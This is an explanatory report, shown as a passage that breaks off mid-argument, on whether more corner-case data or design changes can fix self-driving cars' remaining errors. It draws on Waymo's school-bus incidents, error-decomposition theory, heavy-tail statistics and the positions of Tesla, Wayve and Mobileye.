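# Can more corner-case data fix a self-driving car's last errors, or are some of them limits of its design?

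## How a self-driving car learns, and where its errors come from

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. It senses the road with cameras and, in many designs, with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and an onboard computer uses those readings to plan a path. Robotaxi companies now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Each service stays within an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is allowed to drive itself. These cars handle ordinary traffic well but still fail in corner cases (also "edge cases"), rare driving situations that may never have come up in training. Engineers disagree about whether more data will fix those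 failures.

In autumn 2025, a number of Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. One response is to record many more encounters with school buses and train on them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, describes this as the obvious approach but doubts that it is enough. The other response is to change the system, which Waymo's account to the US road-safety regulator supports (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a bus as blocking it, and the car moved off. These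 cars had already yielded to the bus, so it is hard to see how more recordings of buses would have helped. The software fix did not solve the problem either, since most of the incidents known by November 2026 happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Training on recorded driving

At the centre of a current driving system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training usually begins with recordings of people driving. Each example pairs an input x (a few seconds of sensor data, the car's speed, the route) with an output y, which is what the driver did next. The network f computes its own output f(x), and a loss function ℓ measures how far that output lies from the record, for instance as the squared distance in metres between the two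 paths. Training then lowers the average over all n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The training program takes a handful of examples, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss on them, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats with the next handful. This is called stochastic gradient descent, and using it to reproduce what human drivers did is called imitation learning. The result depends heavily on the training distribution, which is the mix of situations in the data and how often each occurs.

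*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that imitation is commonly only the first of two training stages. It produces a car that merges and yields much as people do, but does worse in rare situations, where examples are few and the human drivers may have reacted inconsistently. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model has no recorded answer to copy. It drives, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes such as a wide safety margin and a penalty for those such as a collision. Training adjusts the model to raise its total score. Waymo's version, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), pairs a simulator with a separate model, the Critic, that grades the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving by the real fleet, and the company generates better alternatives to those episodes as new training examples.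 Reinforcement learning avoids some faults of imitation, but somebody has to write the reward, and the simulated traffic has to behave like real traffic.

### Modular, end-to-end and hybrid designs

For about two decades, most developers built modular systems, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning joined by defined interfaces. Perception might pass on a box marked "bus, stationary, 20 metres ahead". Prediction estimates where the bus will be in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path around or behind it. Engineers can test and replace each part on its own, but anything the box leaves out never reaches the planner. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argues in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the interface between perception and planning loses information, above all about how uncertain the perception was. He adds that many driving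 judgements are hard to write as rules. His example is crossing briefly into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, which is sensible if the view ahead is clear but very hard to express as a formula.

Tesla therefore moved to an end-to-end system, one network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path or control commands. Tesla's network takes in video and outputs the next steering and acceleration values. Engineers can still have the network output traffic lights or road edges for debugging, but only the steering and acceleration values control the car.

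Waymo's hybrid design has three learned components and a separate validation layer. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical descriptions of the scene. A slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third component uses both outputs to generate a path, and the validation layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. During training, error signals run back through all three learned components. For this reason, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training rather than a layout. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also finds that the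 term has several meanings. Anyone who argues that "end-to-end systems cannot do this" needs to specify whether they mean the joint training, the missing interfaces or the missing independent check, because a system can have one of these features without the others.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing compares the model's output with a recording. Suppose a human driver stopped for a bus and waited. The tester feeds the model each frame of that recording and scores the path it proposes. If the model proposes to move off too early, its score drops a little, but the next frame still shows the car where the human driver kept it. The test captures the brief disagreement but not its possible consequences, such as hitting a child crossing the road. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions change what happens next. A car that moves off early is then further forward, with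 different traffic around it and a new decision to make. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the other vehicles don't react to anything the car does.

How much this matters depends on what the open-loop test measures. Earlier work found no reliable link between closed-loop results and the distance between proposed and recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published closed-loop results with published results on a richer open-loop score, which also counts collisions and progress along the route. The two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 where 1 would be perfect agreement, though some methods ranked differently. The evidence is thin, because only eight methods had complete results on both tests. The component that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, while progress along the route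 reached 0.83. Very cautious methods did well in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time. Elluswamy, whose company has good reason to favor large recorded datasets, also warns that excellent open-loop results may not carry over to how the car drives.

### The parts of an error

Learning theory has a standard way of splitting a trained model's error into parts, and it makes the quarrel about data much easier to follow. The version here follows Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a function f, the average it would reach over endlessly many scenes from the training distribution. Write L* for the lowest expected loss that any function of the same inputs could reach. Then

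L(trained model) − L* ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error

L* is the irreducible error. It is above zero whenever the input does not determine the output, which happens in driving for two reasons. First, a truck may hide the stop arm, so that the same camera image fits both "wait" and "go". The remaining error is then dangerous. Second, several actions may be equally safe while the recording holds only one of them. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) centres its analysis on this second case. Here the error arises only because nobody can predict which safe option a particular driver took, so a car with a high L* of this kind may be perfectly safe.

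A network design's model class is the set of all functions it can compute with any parameter values. Approximation error is the gap between the expected loss of the best function in that set and L*. Estimation error, which Jiao and colleagues call statistical error, arises because training uses a finite sample, whose average loss differs from the true expected loss. Optimisation error arises when the training procedure does not reach the lowest average loss the network could achieve on the training examples.

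All of this assumes that the road has the same mix of scenes as the recordings. If it doesn't, the error includes another term, which is the loss on the road minus the loss on the training distribution. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on dry days and wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the two groups, and the model may treat it as dry or wet. A frozen road is far outside both, so the model has no basis for a response.

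More data of the same kind directly reduces only the estimation error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a larger sample makes the measured average a more accurate estimate of the true one, while a wider model class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error. More data also helps indirectly, because a company can then train a larger network without overfitting. Data of a different kind, such as recordings from icy roads, can shrink the mismatch term. A new sensor can lower L*, which is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs.

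Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the rate at which a car mishandles stopped school buses is the sum of four parts. Irreducible error contributes 0.2%, approximation error 0.3% and optimisation error 0.1%. Estimation error starts at 2% with 10,000 recorded encounters and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

| Recorded encounters | Estimation error | Other three parts | Total |
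|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00% | 0.60% | 2.60% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.62% |

The first hundredfold increase in recordings removes more than two thirds of the failures. The next removes 0.18 of a percentage point, and no amount of further recording brings the total below the error floor of 0.6%. Suppose that one in fifty buses on real roads is of a type missing from the recordings, and that the car fails on half of those. This would add about one percentage point, more than everything else in the bottom row combined, and no number of further recordings without that type of bus would reduce it.

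### Average loss and rare harm

The table counts failures among school buses only, whereas training averages the loss over all scenes, most of which are uneventful. Suppose a car always fails in a situation that it meets once in a million scenes, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The situation then adds 0.000001 to the average. Reducing the error on ordinary scenes from 1% to 0.99% lowers the average a hundred times as much as eliminating the rare failure. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average, so the rare case has almost no influence on them.

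If a scene lasts ten seconds, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, passes through nearly eleven million scenes daily. A failure that occurs in one scene in a million therefore happens about eleven times a day.

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, consider a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. If this situation has probability p, failing in it every time adds only an amount proportional to p to the system's expected loss, and the mean time between failures may still look acceptable. The failure worries them because it is reproducible. The car will do the wrong thing whenever it meets a fallen motorcyclist in roughly those conditions. The risk also has a "heavy tail", meaning that there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much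 of it.

An engineer can give a rare scene more weight in the average error that training minimizes, but only if they already know about the scene. Minimizing the error on the single worst example, which might not require knowing the scene in advance, works badly with real recordings because one wrongly labelled clip can dominate the training.

### Five meanings of "architectural limit"

In the rest of this report, an architectural limit is a source of error that remains when more data of the same kind is added. People apply the phrase to at least five different things, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

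Sometimes the claimed limit is in the inputs. The claim is that the same sensor readings can arise in two situations that require different actions, so no function of those readings can act correctly in both. This is a claim about L*. Waymo holds that cameras alone are not enough. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that weak sensing makes the safety curve flatten "way too early". Nebot and Berrio Perez report Tesla's position that a camera-only system with enough real-world data can match or exceed one that combines several sensors. The two companies disagree partly about how well the car should drive. Dolgov grants that people drive with just their eyes and that cameras would be a reasonable choice for roughly matching human performance, but he objects to relying on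 them alone for a standard well above that.

A limit in the model class means that the readings contain the answer, but no setting of the network's parameters computes it. This is a weak claim about neural networks in general, because classical theorems show that even a network with one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Later results relate the error to the network's size. For functions with s bounded derivatives and d input variables, the guaranteed error falls as the number of parameters to the power −s/d, apart from logarithmic factors. With one derivative and ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes about a thousand times as many parameters, and a camera image has millions of inputs. However, the guarantee covers the worst such function, and driving may be far easier. The claim is stronger for networks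 that run on the car's computer, which has to answer within a fraction of a second. Waymo says its largest models are too big to run on its vehicles, so it trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. Whether any network of that smaller size can handle the rare cases well enough is an empirical question.

A car can generalise badly even if its inputs and model class are fine. Many functions fit the recordings equally well but differ elsewhere, and the complaint is that training tends to settle on one that goes wrong in new situations. For example, a car could learn when to stop from what the surrounding drivers do, which works on nearly every recorded day but fails when those drivers are wrong or absent. Koopman worries about ordinary things in new combinations. A stop sign on a fixed post with a pedestrian leaning on it calls for different behaviour from a stop sign on a pole held by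 a road worker. Elluswamy accepts that a Tesla network, which has to reduce about two billion units of input to two numbers, could pick up spurious correlations. His remedy is carefully selected data from a very large fleet. Koopman replies that the combinations are, for practical purposes, infinite. Neither man disputes how the failure arises, but they disagree about whether anyone can collect enough variety to prevent it.

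The training objective can also be the limit. On this view, a model that reached the lowest possible loss would still drive wrongly because the loss measures the wrong thing. Averaging over scenes is one example. Another is imitation, which rewards driving like humans, including their bad habits. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. A perfect imitator of that morning's traffic would have passed it too, and more recordings of such mornings would only have reinforced that behavior. Reinforcement learning is meant to answer this objection, so a critic of imitation and a defender of "learning from data" may not disagree.

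The last possible source of error is the structure of the whole system. On this account, a failure comes from how the parts are joined and would survive better training of any one of them. Waymo's recall fits this description, as does the Austin incident, in which the car stopped, asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, received the answer "No" and drove on. These cases are difficult to reconcile with Koopman's suggestion that, equipment defects aside, any mistake is by definition an edge case on which the car was under-trained. If under-training explains every mistake, no mistake could count as evidence against that explanation, and the Austin failure also involved a person's wrong answer.

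Waymo and Tesla each see structural limits in the other's design. Waymo considers a single network hazardous without an independent check, and it calls its own validation layer non-negotiable. Tesla objects to hand-made interfaces because they throw information away. Waymo also believes more data helps, since it says that using fewer and larger models lets it benefit from the same scaling laws as language models.

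Some warnings about limits concern none of the five. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a small mathematical model to argue that there are "fundamental" limits on learning from rare cases. In that model, the input fully determines the right answer in every rare case, and they write down network parameters that produce it. Training still finds the right answers, but very slowly, because random variation in the common examples obscures the signal from the rare ones. By the strict definition this is estimation error, and more data removes it. But if the required amount is more than a fleet could record in a century, an engineer has the same reason to change the system as if the limit were absolute.

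## The case that enough driving data will cover the rare errors

Tesla and the British company Wayve are prominent defenders of the view that one large network, trained on enough varied driving, will learn to handle rare situations as well as common ones. They argue that hand-written parts limit a driving system, and that learning with more computing power has outperformed hand-written knowledge in other fields. On this view, a large fleet meets very rare events regularly, so only a company with a small fleet would need a century to record enough of them. A network that has learned from many different cases should also handle new cases that fall between them.

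### Learning instead of writing rules

Ashok Elluswamy presented Tesla's case at a workshop of the ICCV computer-vision conference in October 2025. He argued that hand-made interfaces lose information, and he gave several examples of judgements that are hard to write as rules. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on speed and situation. One of his clips shows a Tesla waiting until the last of several chickens has crossed the road. In another, the car reverses and goes around some geese that are standing still. A programmer would need a rule to distinguish crossing birds from resting ones, and then more rules for other animals. The clips show good judgement in odd scenes, but Tesla chose them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same network gets such scenes wrong.

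The general form of this argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs eventually did worse than general methods based on search and learning, which kept improving as computing power became cheaper. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, sees driving following the same path as language models and game-playing programs.

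This history is decent evidence about which kind of method will be ahead in the long run, but weaker evidence that the leading method will be safe enough, since a speech recogniser that gets one word in fifty wrong is still useful. A chess program can also play itself millions of times under exact rules and at no risk, which a car on a public road cannot do. Sutton's lesson is more about computing power than recordings, so Waymo, which also relies on large learned models, could cite it too.

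Kendall holds a more qualified version of this position. Because driving is a matter of safety, he says, "we can't just pump more data in" and hope that the errors disappear, so the architecture has to be safe by design. He still wants that architecture to learn end to end. In his view, combining a learned network with a rule-based system often gives the worst of both.

### From two billion inputs to two outputs

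Elluswamy acknowledged that end-to-end learning is hard, citing two billion inputs for only two outputs. Video accounts for most of those inputs, since eight five-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second produce about 1.7 billion patches of 5 × 5 pixels in thirty seconds.

With so many inputs, a network is at high risk of learning spurious correlations. If it learns to stop at red lights because the cars ahead stop, it will fail when it reaches a junction first. Training on recordings of cars arriving first would correct this, if there are enough for the mistake to raise the loss noticeably. Varied data can therefore separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it, which is why Tesla regards its fleet as the remedy.

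According to the talk, that fleet supplies 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is dull, and it is far more than Tesla could store, so the company saves only selected clips. It finds them with explicit triggers, with small networks that detect a particular kind of scene, and by comparing the model's predictions with what then happened. The comparison is the most important of these methods for corner cases, because nobody has to think of the scene in advance, but it will miss scenes in which the model and the human driver make the same mistake. Elluswamy's examples of rare clips came from people driving manually, and he said such scenes would be very hard to stage.

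Tesla also uses ordinary driving to train another network, which generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Even poor driving is good enough for this. The driving network can then practise in the resulting simulator. Engineers can rerun an old failure with newer software, or alter a real recording so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. However, the simulator learned how traffic behaves from recordings, so its version of an event unlike any of them may be wrong.

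### How often a fleet meets a rare event

Suppose an event happens on average once every 100 million miles and is equally likely on every mile. A fleet that drives N miles would encounter it an average of N / 100,000,000 times, and the chance of encountering it at least once is 1 − e^(−N / 100,000,000). Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait more than 8,000 years on average to encounter it.

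Tesla's customers would wait three or four days. Many of them use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a person watches, ready to take over. In spring 2026 they were covering roughly 29 million miles a day with it, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*. That is 10.6 billion miles a year. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, the 500 years of driving a day comes to about 131 million miles, so it must also include cars that people drive themselves.

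Robotaxi fleets are far smaller. Tesla's had driven 10 million miles by 2 December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and Waymo's had driven more than 200 million by August. The table gives the expected number of encounters with the event and with one a thousand times rarer.

| Driving | Miles | Event once in 100 million miles | Event once in 100 billion miles |
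|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, total | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Waymo robotaxis, total | 200 million | 2 | 0.002 |
| Teslas with FSD engaged, one year | 10.6 billion | 106 | 0.1 |
| All Teslas, one year (estimate) | 48 billion | 480 | 0.5 |

The third column is the best argument for a large fleet. There is about a one-in-seven chance that Waymo's cars have never encountered the event, while Tesla could collect a hundred examples in a year if its data-collection triggers caught them.

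The argument is weakest for events as rare as those in the last column. One kind of event that rare hardly matters by itself, but there are many kinds, and together they do. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Together they occur once in 10 million miles, so the cars using FSD meet about a thousand such events a year. Nearly all of these are of different kinds, which leaves about 9,000 kinds that the fleet has not met after a year. Even the mileage of every Tesla on the road would leave about 6,200 unmet in that time.

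It is also optimistic to assume that a rare event is equally likely on every mile. A fleet will never encounter an event that needs snow, trams or a particular country's road signs if it doesn't drive where those are found.

### Situations that no recording contains

Kendall accepts that no training set will ever hold every experience. Every drive brings something new, he says, so a car has to reason about things it hasn't seen. On the day of the interview, his car came upon a road worker at a pedestrian crossing who was rolling out something like a carpet and had no intention of stepping into the road. The car had to work out whether it could pass without yielding. It had probably never seen that exact scene, but it could have learned about road workers, crossings and people's intentions separately.

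Elluswamy's best example is a motorway clip in which a car ahead spins out of control, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking quite hard, at about 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier. He takes this as a sign that the network predicted the rebound, and he credits a large amount of data covering the corner cases. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to brake for any car that is visibly out of control. That would be valuable too, but it requires much less prediction. Without knowing how many spinning cars were in the training data, an outsider can't tell whether the situation was new to the network.

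Wayve's expansion to new places offers more systematic evidence. The company has no customer fleet like Tesla's and relies more on varied data. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that it has tens of petabytes of training data, much of it from its own drivers and from the delivery vans of partners such as Ocado and DPD. After Wayve expanded to the United States in late 2024, its model approached its British performance with only 500 hours of additional American data, according to company figures in Autonomous Vehicle International. In Tokyo, Wayve was giving journalists rides in a Nissan four months after first driving there.

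By February 2026, Wayve had reported "zero-shot" driving in more than 500 cities, using a model trained on data from over 70 countries, in an announcement carried by the Canadian pension fund OTPP. Wayve (2025) describes this as a single model that learns from data around the world and applies what it has learned anywhere.

"Zero-shot" here means that Wayve did not tune the model for a city before driving in it. According to Wayve's slides, partners had supplied a little data from some of these cities, such as Seattle, but there were no recordings from others, such as Varese in Italy. Driving in Varese therefore required the model to generalise, which is evidence against the idea that these networks only repeat what they have seen.

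Success in new cities is much weaker evidence that a network can handle rare events. A new city changes what a car meets constantly, such as lane markings, signs and local driving habits, and a short visit is enough to test those. If Wayve had driven 1,000 miles in each of 500 cities, it would have covered 500,000 miles and had about a 1 in 200 chance of meeting an event that happens once every 100 million miles. A network could pass in every city and still mishandle most rare events.

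Kendall is sure that, "at the limit", scaling up the current approach would produce a car that can drive anywhere. But he adds that with unlimited data the network would amount to a lookup table, which is neither economically nor technically feasible. He wants a system that learns more from each example. He therefore disagrees with the sceptics less than it first appears, because how much a system learns from each example depends on the system as well as on the data.

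Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) observes that the best human drivers can handle a wide range of situations safely without having encountered every possible one. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for sixty years covers only 720,000 miles. This gives some hope that a car could generalise well too, but it casts doubt on the claim that billions of miles are what self-driving cars need. However, people also bring to driving a lifetime of knowledge about objects and other people.

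### The ten-billion-mile prediction

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", as Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* reports. Musk's 2016 plan for Tesla had given a figure of 6 billion miles, but that was an estimate of the driving needed for regulators worldwide to approve self-driving, not an amount of training data. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) is therefore a little unfair in accusing Musk of shifting the target.

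The fleet had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD when Musk wrote this, and Electrek expected it to reach 10 billion around July. It passed 10 billion by mid-May, after its daily mileage had doubled since the start of the year. Carscoops gives the total as 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities.

More than six months later, private Teslas still needed a driver. Tesla sent version 15 of FSD to the first customers in November, but they had to supervise it (Schock 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*). In October, Elluswamy had said that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and then only for owners who add their car to Tesla's robotaxi fleet (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident of driverless operation "everywhere on Earth next year"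 (Ehsan 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

Tesla's driverless taxi service grew quickly in 2026. It had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and nearly 2 million by 21 October. In October, Lambert described the service as limited to small zones and low-speed routes that largely avoided highways. By December it operated in eight cities in Texas and Florida.

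Kothari notes that Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles announced that month include supervised driving, so they may not all have been driverless. To add 8 million driverless miles in six weeks, each of the roughly 1,300 cars now in the fleet would have needed to drive about 150 miles a day. That is possible for a taxi, but it would mean that daily mileage rose ninefold from the preceding weeks.

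Sina Auto, a Chinese news site, reports in *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) that by Tesla's account the service caused no injuries and set off no airbags between 22 January and 18 October. This is a good start, but it covers fewer than 2 million driverless miles. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such crashes could still be as high as one in about 670,000 miles. Tesla puts the average American driver at one major collision in about 660,000 miles, though the two figures may not count the same crashes.

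Tesla keeps only a small part of what its cars record, so ten billion miles with FSD engaged do not amount to ten billion miles of training data. It also uses data from people driving themselves. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the software that interprets camera images in version 15 learned partly from millions of internet videos. And when a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows that the driver was worried, but not whether the car would have crashed.

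A mileage total also doesn't show which situations the cars met. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) asks whether miles driven by much worse versions of FSD should count toward the 10-billion-mile figure, and whether that figure applies to places with snow or only to places like Texas. It also points to Waymo, which was already running driverless taxis after well over 100 million miles. Waymo's example shows that 10 billion miles can't be a general requirement for driving without a human, but it doesn't show that Tesla needs equally little data, because Waymo uses more sensors and limits where its cars drive. Tesla's driverless taxis started in January, before its fleet had reached 10 billion miles.

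Musk called 10 billion miles necessary but did not say they would be sufficient, so passing that total without unsupervised private cars counts against his forecasting more than against the case for data. He also did not publish how he derived the figure, so nobody can say which assumption failed. A testable prediction would specify how the rate of a particular kind of failure should fall as the data grows, the sort of curve that researchers measure in scaling studies. Tesla claims a 25-fold reduction in critical interventions by drivers for version 15, but Nedelea notes that the company has not disclosed the starting rate or the driving conditions.

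## The case for changing which examples the system learns from

A rough curve of this kind follows from how often different situations occur. If driving has a heavy tail of rare situations, each further year of ordinary driving removes less of the remaining risk than the year before. Some researchers conclude that what the training data contains matters more than how much of it there is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the fullest case for this in the two essays that Mobileye published in May 2026. They agree with Tesla and Wayve that a driving system should learn from a lot of data, but they think developers should look for the kinds of scene where the system fails and concentrate the training on those.

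The essays are not neutral, because they promote a tool that Mobileye built. Mobileye sells driving systems to carmakers, and Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, reports that the company will also compete with those customers. The essays' mathematics is public, though, so anyone can check it.

### What a heavy tail demands of a fleet

Number the kinds of driving situation from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that kind i has a probability proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. The closer b is to 1, the heavier the tail. After T recorded scenes, a fleet has probably met every kind whose probability is well above 1/T and missed most of those well below it. The boundary lies near rank T^(1/b). The probabilities of all the kinds beyond rank i add up to something proportional to i^(1−b), so the chance that the next scene is of a kind the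 fleet has never met is

unseen share ∝ T^(−(b−1)/b)

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this law for one of the simplest possible learners, which memorises the right answer to each situation it meets and fails on anything new. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derived the same exponent from a general model of how people and machines gain experience.

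With b = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the unseen share takes 2⁵, or 32, times as much data. A fleet that has recorded for one year would need 32 years in total, at the same annual mileage, to halve it, and 1,024 years to halve it again. With b = 2, the first halving would take four years. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on b, which neither Hutter nor Novikov estimates from driving data.

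The law also assumes that the list of situations is endless. If the list is finite, the unseen share eventually falls exponentially, according to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), but only once the fleet has started to meet even the rarest kinds. Unseen harm may fall more slowly than the unseen share, however, if rare situations do more harm each time they occur. Suppose that frequency falls as i^(−1.5), but frequency multiplied by harm falls only as i^(−1.25). The paper's formula then gives an exponent of 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, so halving the unseen harm takes 64 times the data, compared with 8 times for halving the unseen share of scenes.

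Defenders of large fleets will object most to the model's assumption that the learner only memorises. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation, which Kendall and Elluswamy rely on. If a network generalises well, its errors could fall faster than the share of situations missing from its training data.

### Surprises that keep arriving after each fix

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) calculated how a heavy tail of rare surprises affects a company that test-drives its cars and fixes the failures it finds. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the company sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion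 miles, the company sees only 1% of them. Even after it fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The company can tell which kind of tail it faces by counting repeats, since the failure rate at the start is the same in both cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, about 900 of the thousand surprises in the test would be repeats of earlier ones, compared with only about five if there were 100,000 kinds.

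Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". This is a shortage of data rather than an architectural limit, since a trillion miles of driving would reveal nearly all of the 100,000 kinds of corner case. At the 48 billion miles a year estimated earlier, all Teslas together would drive that far in about 21 years, which is slow but more plausible than it must have seemed in 2018.

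The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix covered a family of 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would form 100 families, and the car would meet each family once in 100 million miles, as in Koopman's hopeful case. So his argument depends on how far a fix generalises. Koopman wrote in 2018 that it would help to use road data to work out whole classes of unusual situations.

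Koopman has since become more doubtful about the fixes themselves. He now warns that extra training may fail even for a known situation, as it apparently did when a school district helped Waymo collect recordings of its buses. He guesses that end-to-end learning makes faulty behavior hard to remove because engineers can't easily work out which data would change it.

### Why a rare example teaches so little

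A self-driving system may learn little from a rare event even if the fleet has recorded it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to the gradient, the average direction in which a batch of examples pushes the network's parameters. Suppose only critical events, such as crashes and near misses, carry useful information about safety, and the pushes from ordinary scenes cancel out on average. Those pushes won't cancel exactly in any one batch, so they add random variation to the gradient.

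Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient with one that sets the contributions from ordinary scenes to zero. Both are correct on average, but if critical events make up a share ρ of the scenes, the usual gradient has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other. With one critical event in a million scenes, the usual gradient needs a batch at least a million times larger to be equally precise.

The theorem assumes that an ordinary scene changes the parameters about as much as a critical one. As Liu and Feng say, this is most plausible early in training, when the network gets nearly everything wrong. Once the network drives well in normal traffic, ordinary scenes should change its parameters only slightly, and the problem should ease.

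The obvious remedy is to train only on critical events, which requires defining them first. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses how to avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Feng worked on, approaches the problem in stages, each of which makes critical events a larger share of the data. Liu and Feng also suggest reasoning from ordinary events to rare ones, as people seem to do after less than 100 hours of driving lessons. They also propose using roadside sensors to make dangerous situations less frequent.

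### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a reason why ordinary scenes might keep disturbing the training of a network that already handles them well. Some scenes offer several safe choices, such as pulling out from behind a parked van or waiting a moment. Even after a network has correctly learned that the two are equally likely, each recording still pushes it towards whichever choice that driver made.

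In their mathematical model, 90% of the data is one common type of example with two correct answers, and the training label is one of the two, picked at random. The other 10% is a heavy tail of rare examples, each with a single fixed answer. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time.

To learn a rare example of probability p, the training has to move some of the parameters in one particular direction. Over T steps the example appears about pT times and pushes the same way each time, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples push at random. In an input space with d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random push falls along any one direction, and T random pushes add up to about √T rather than T. The noise therefore grows as √(T/d), and

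signal ÷ noise = pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

Training learns the example reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d p²), up to a constant

Suppose d is 100 and the example occurs once in a million scenes. Training then needs about 10 billion steps, in which the example appears 10,000 times. An example that is ten times rarer needs a trillion steps and has to appear 100,000 times. So a rarer case takes more encounters to learn, as well as longer to turn up.

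Combining this requirement with the heavy tail halves the exponent of the coverage law, so the share of scenes the network has not yet learned falls as T to the power −(b−1)/(2b). The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the remaining share under each law.

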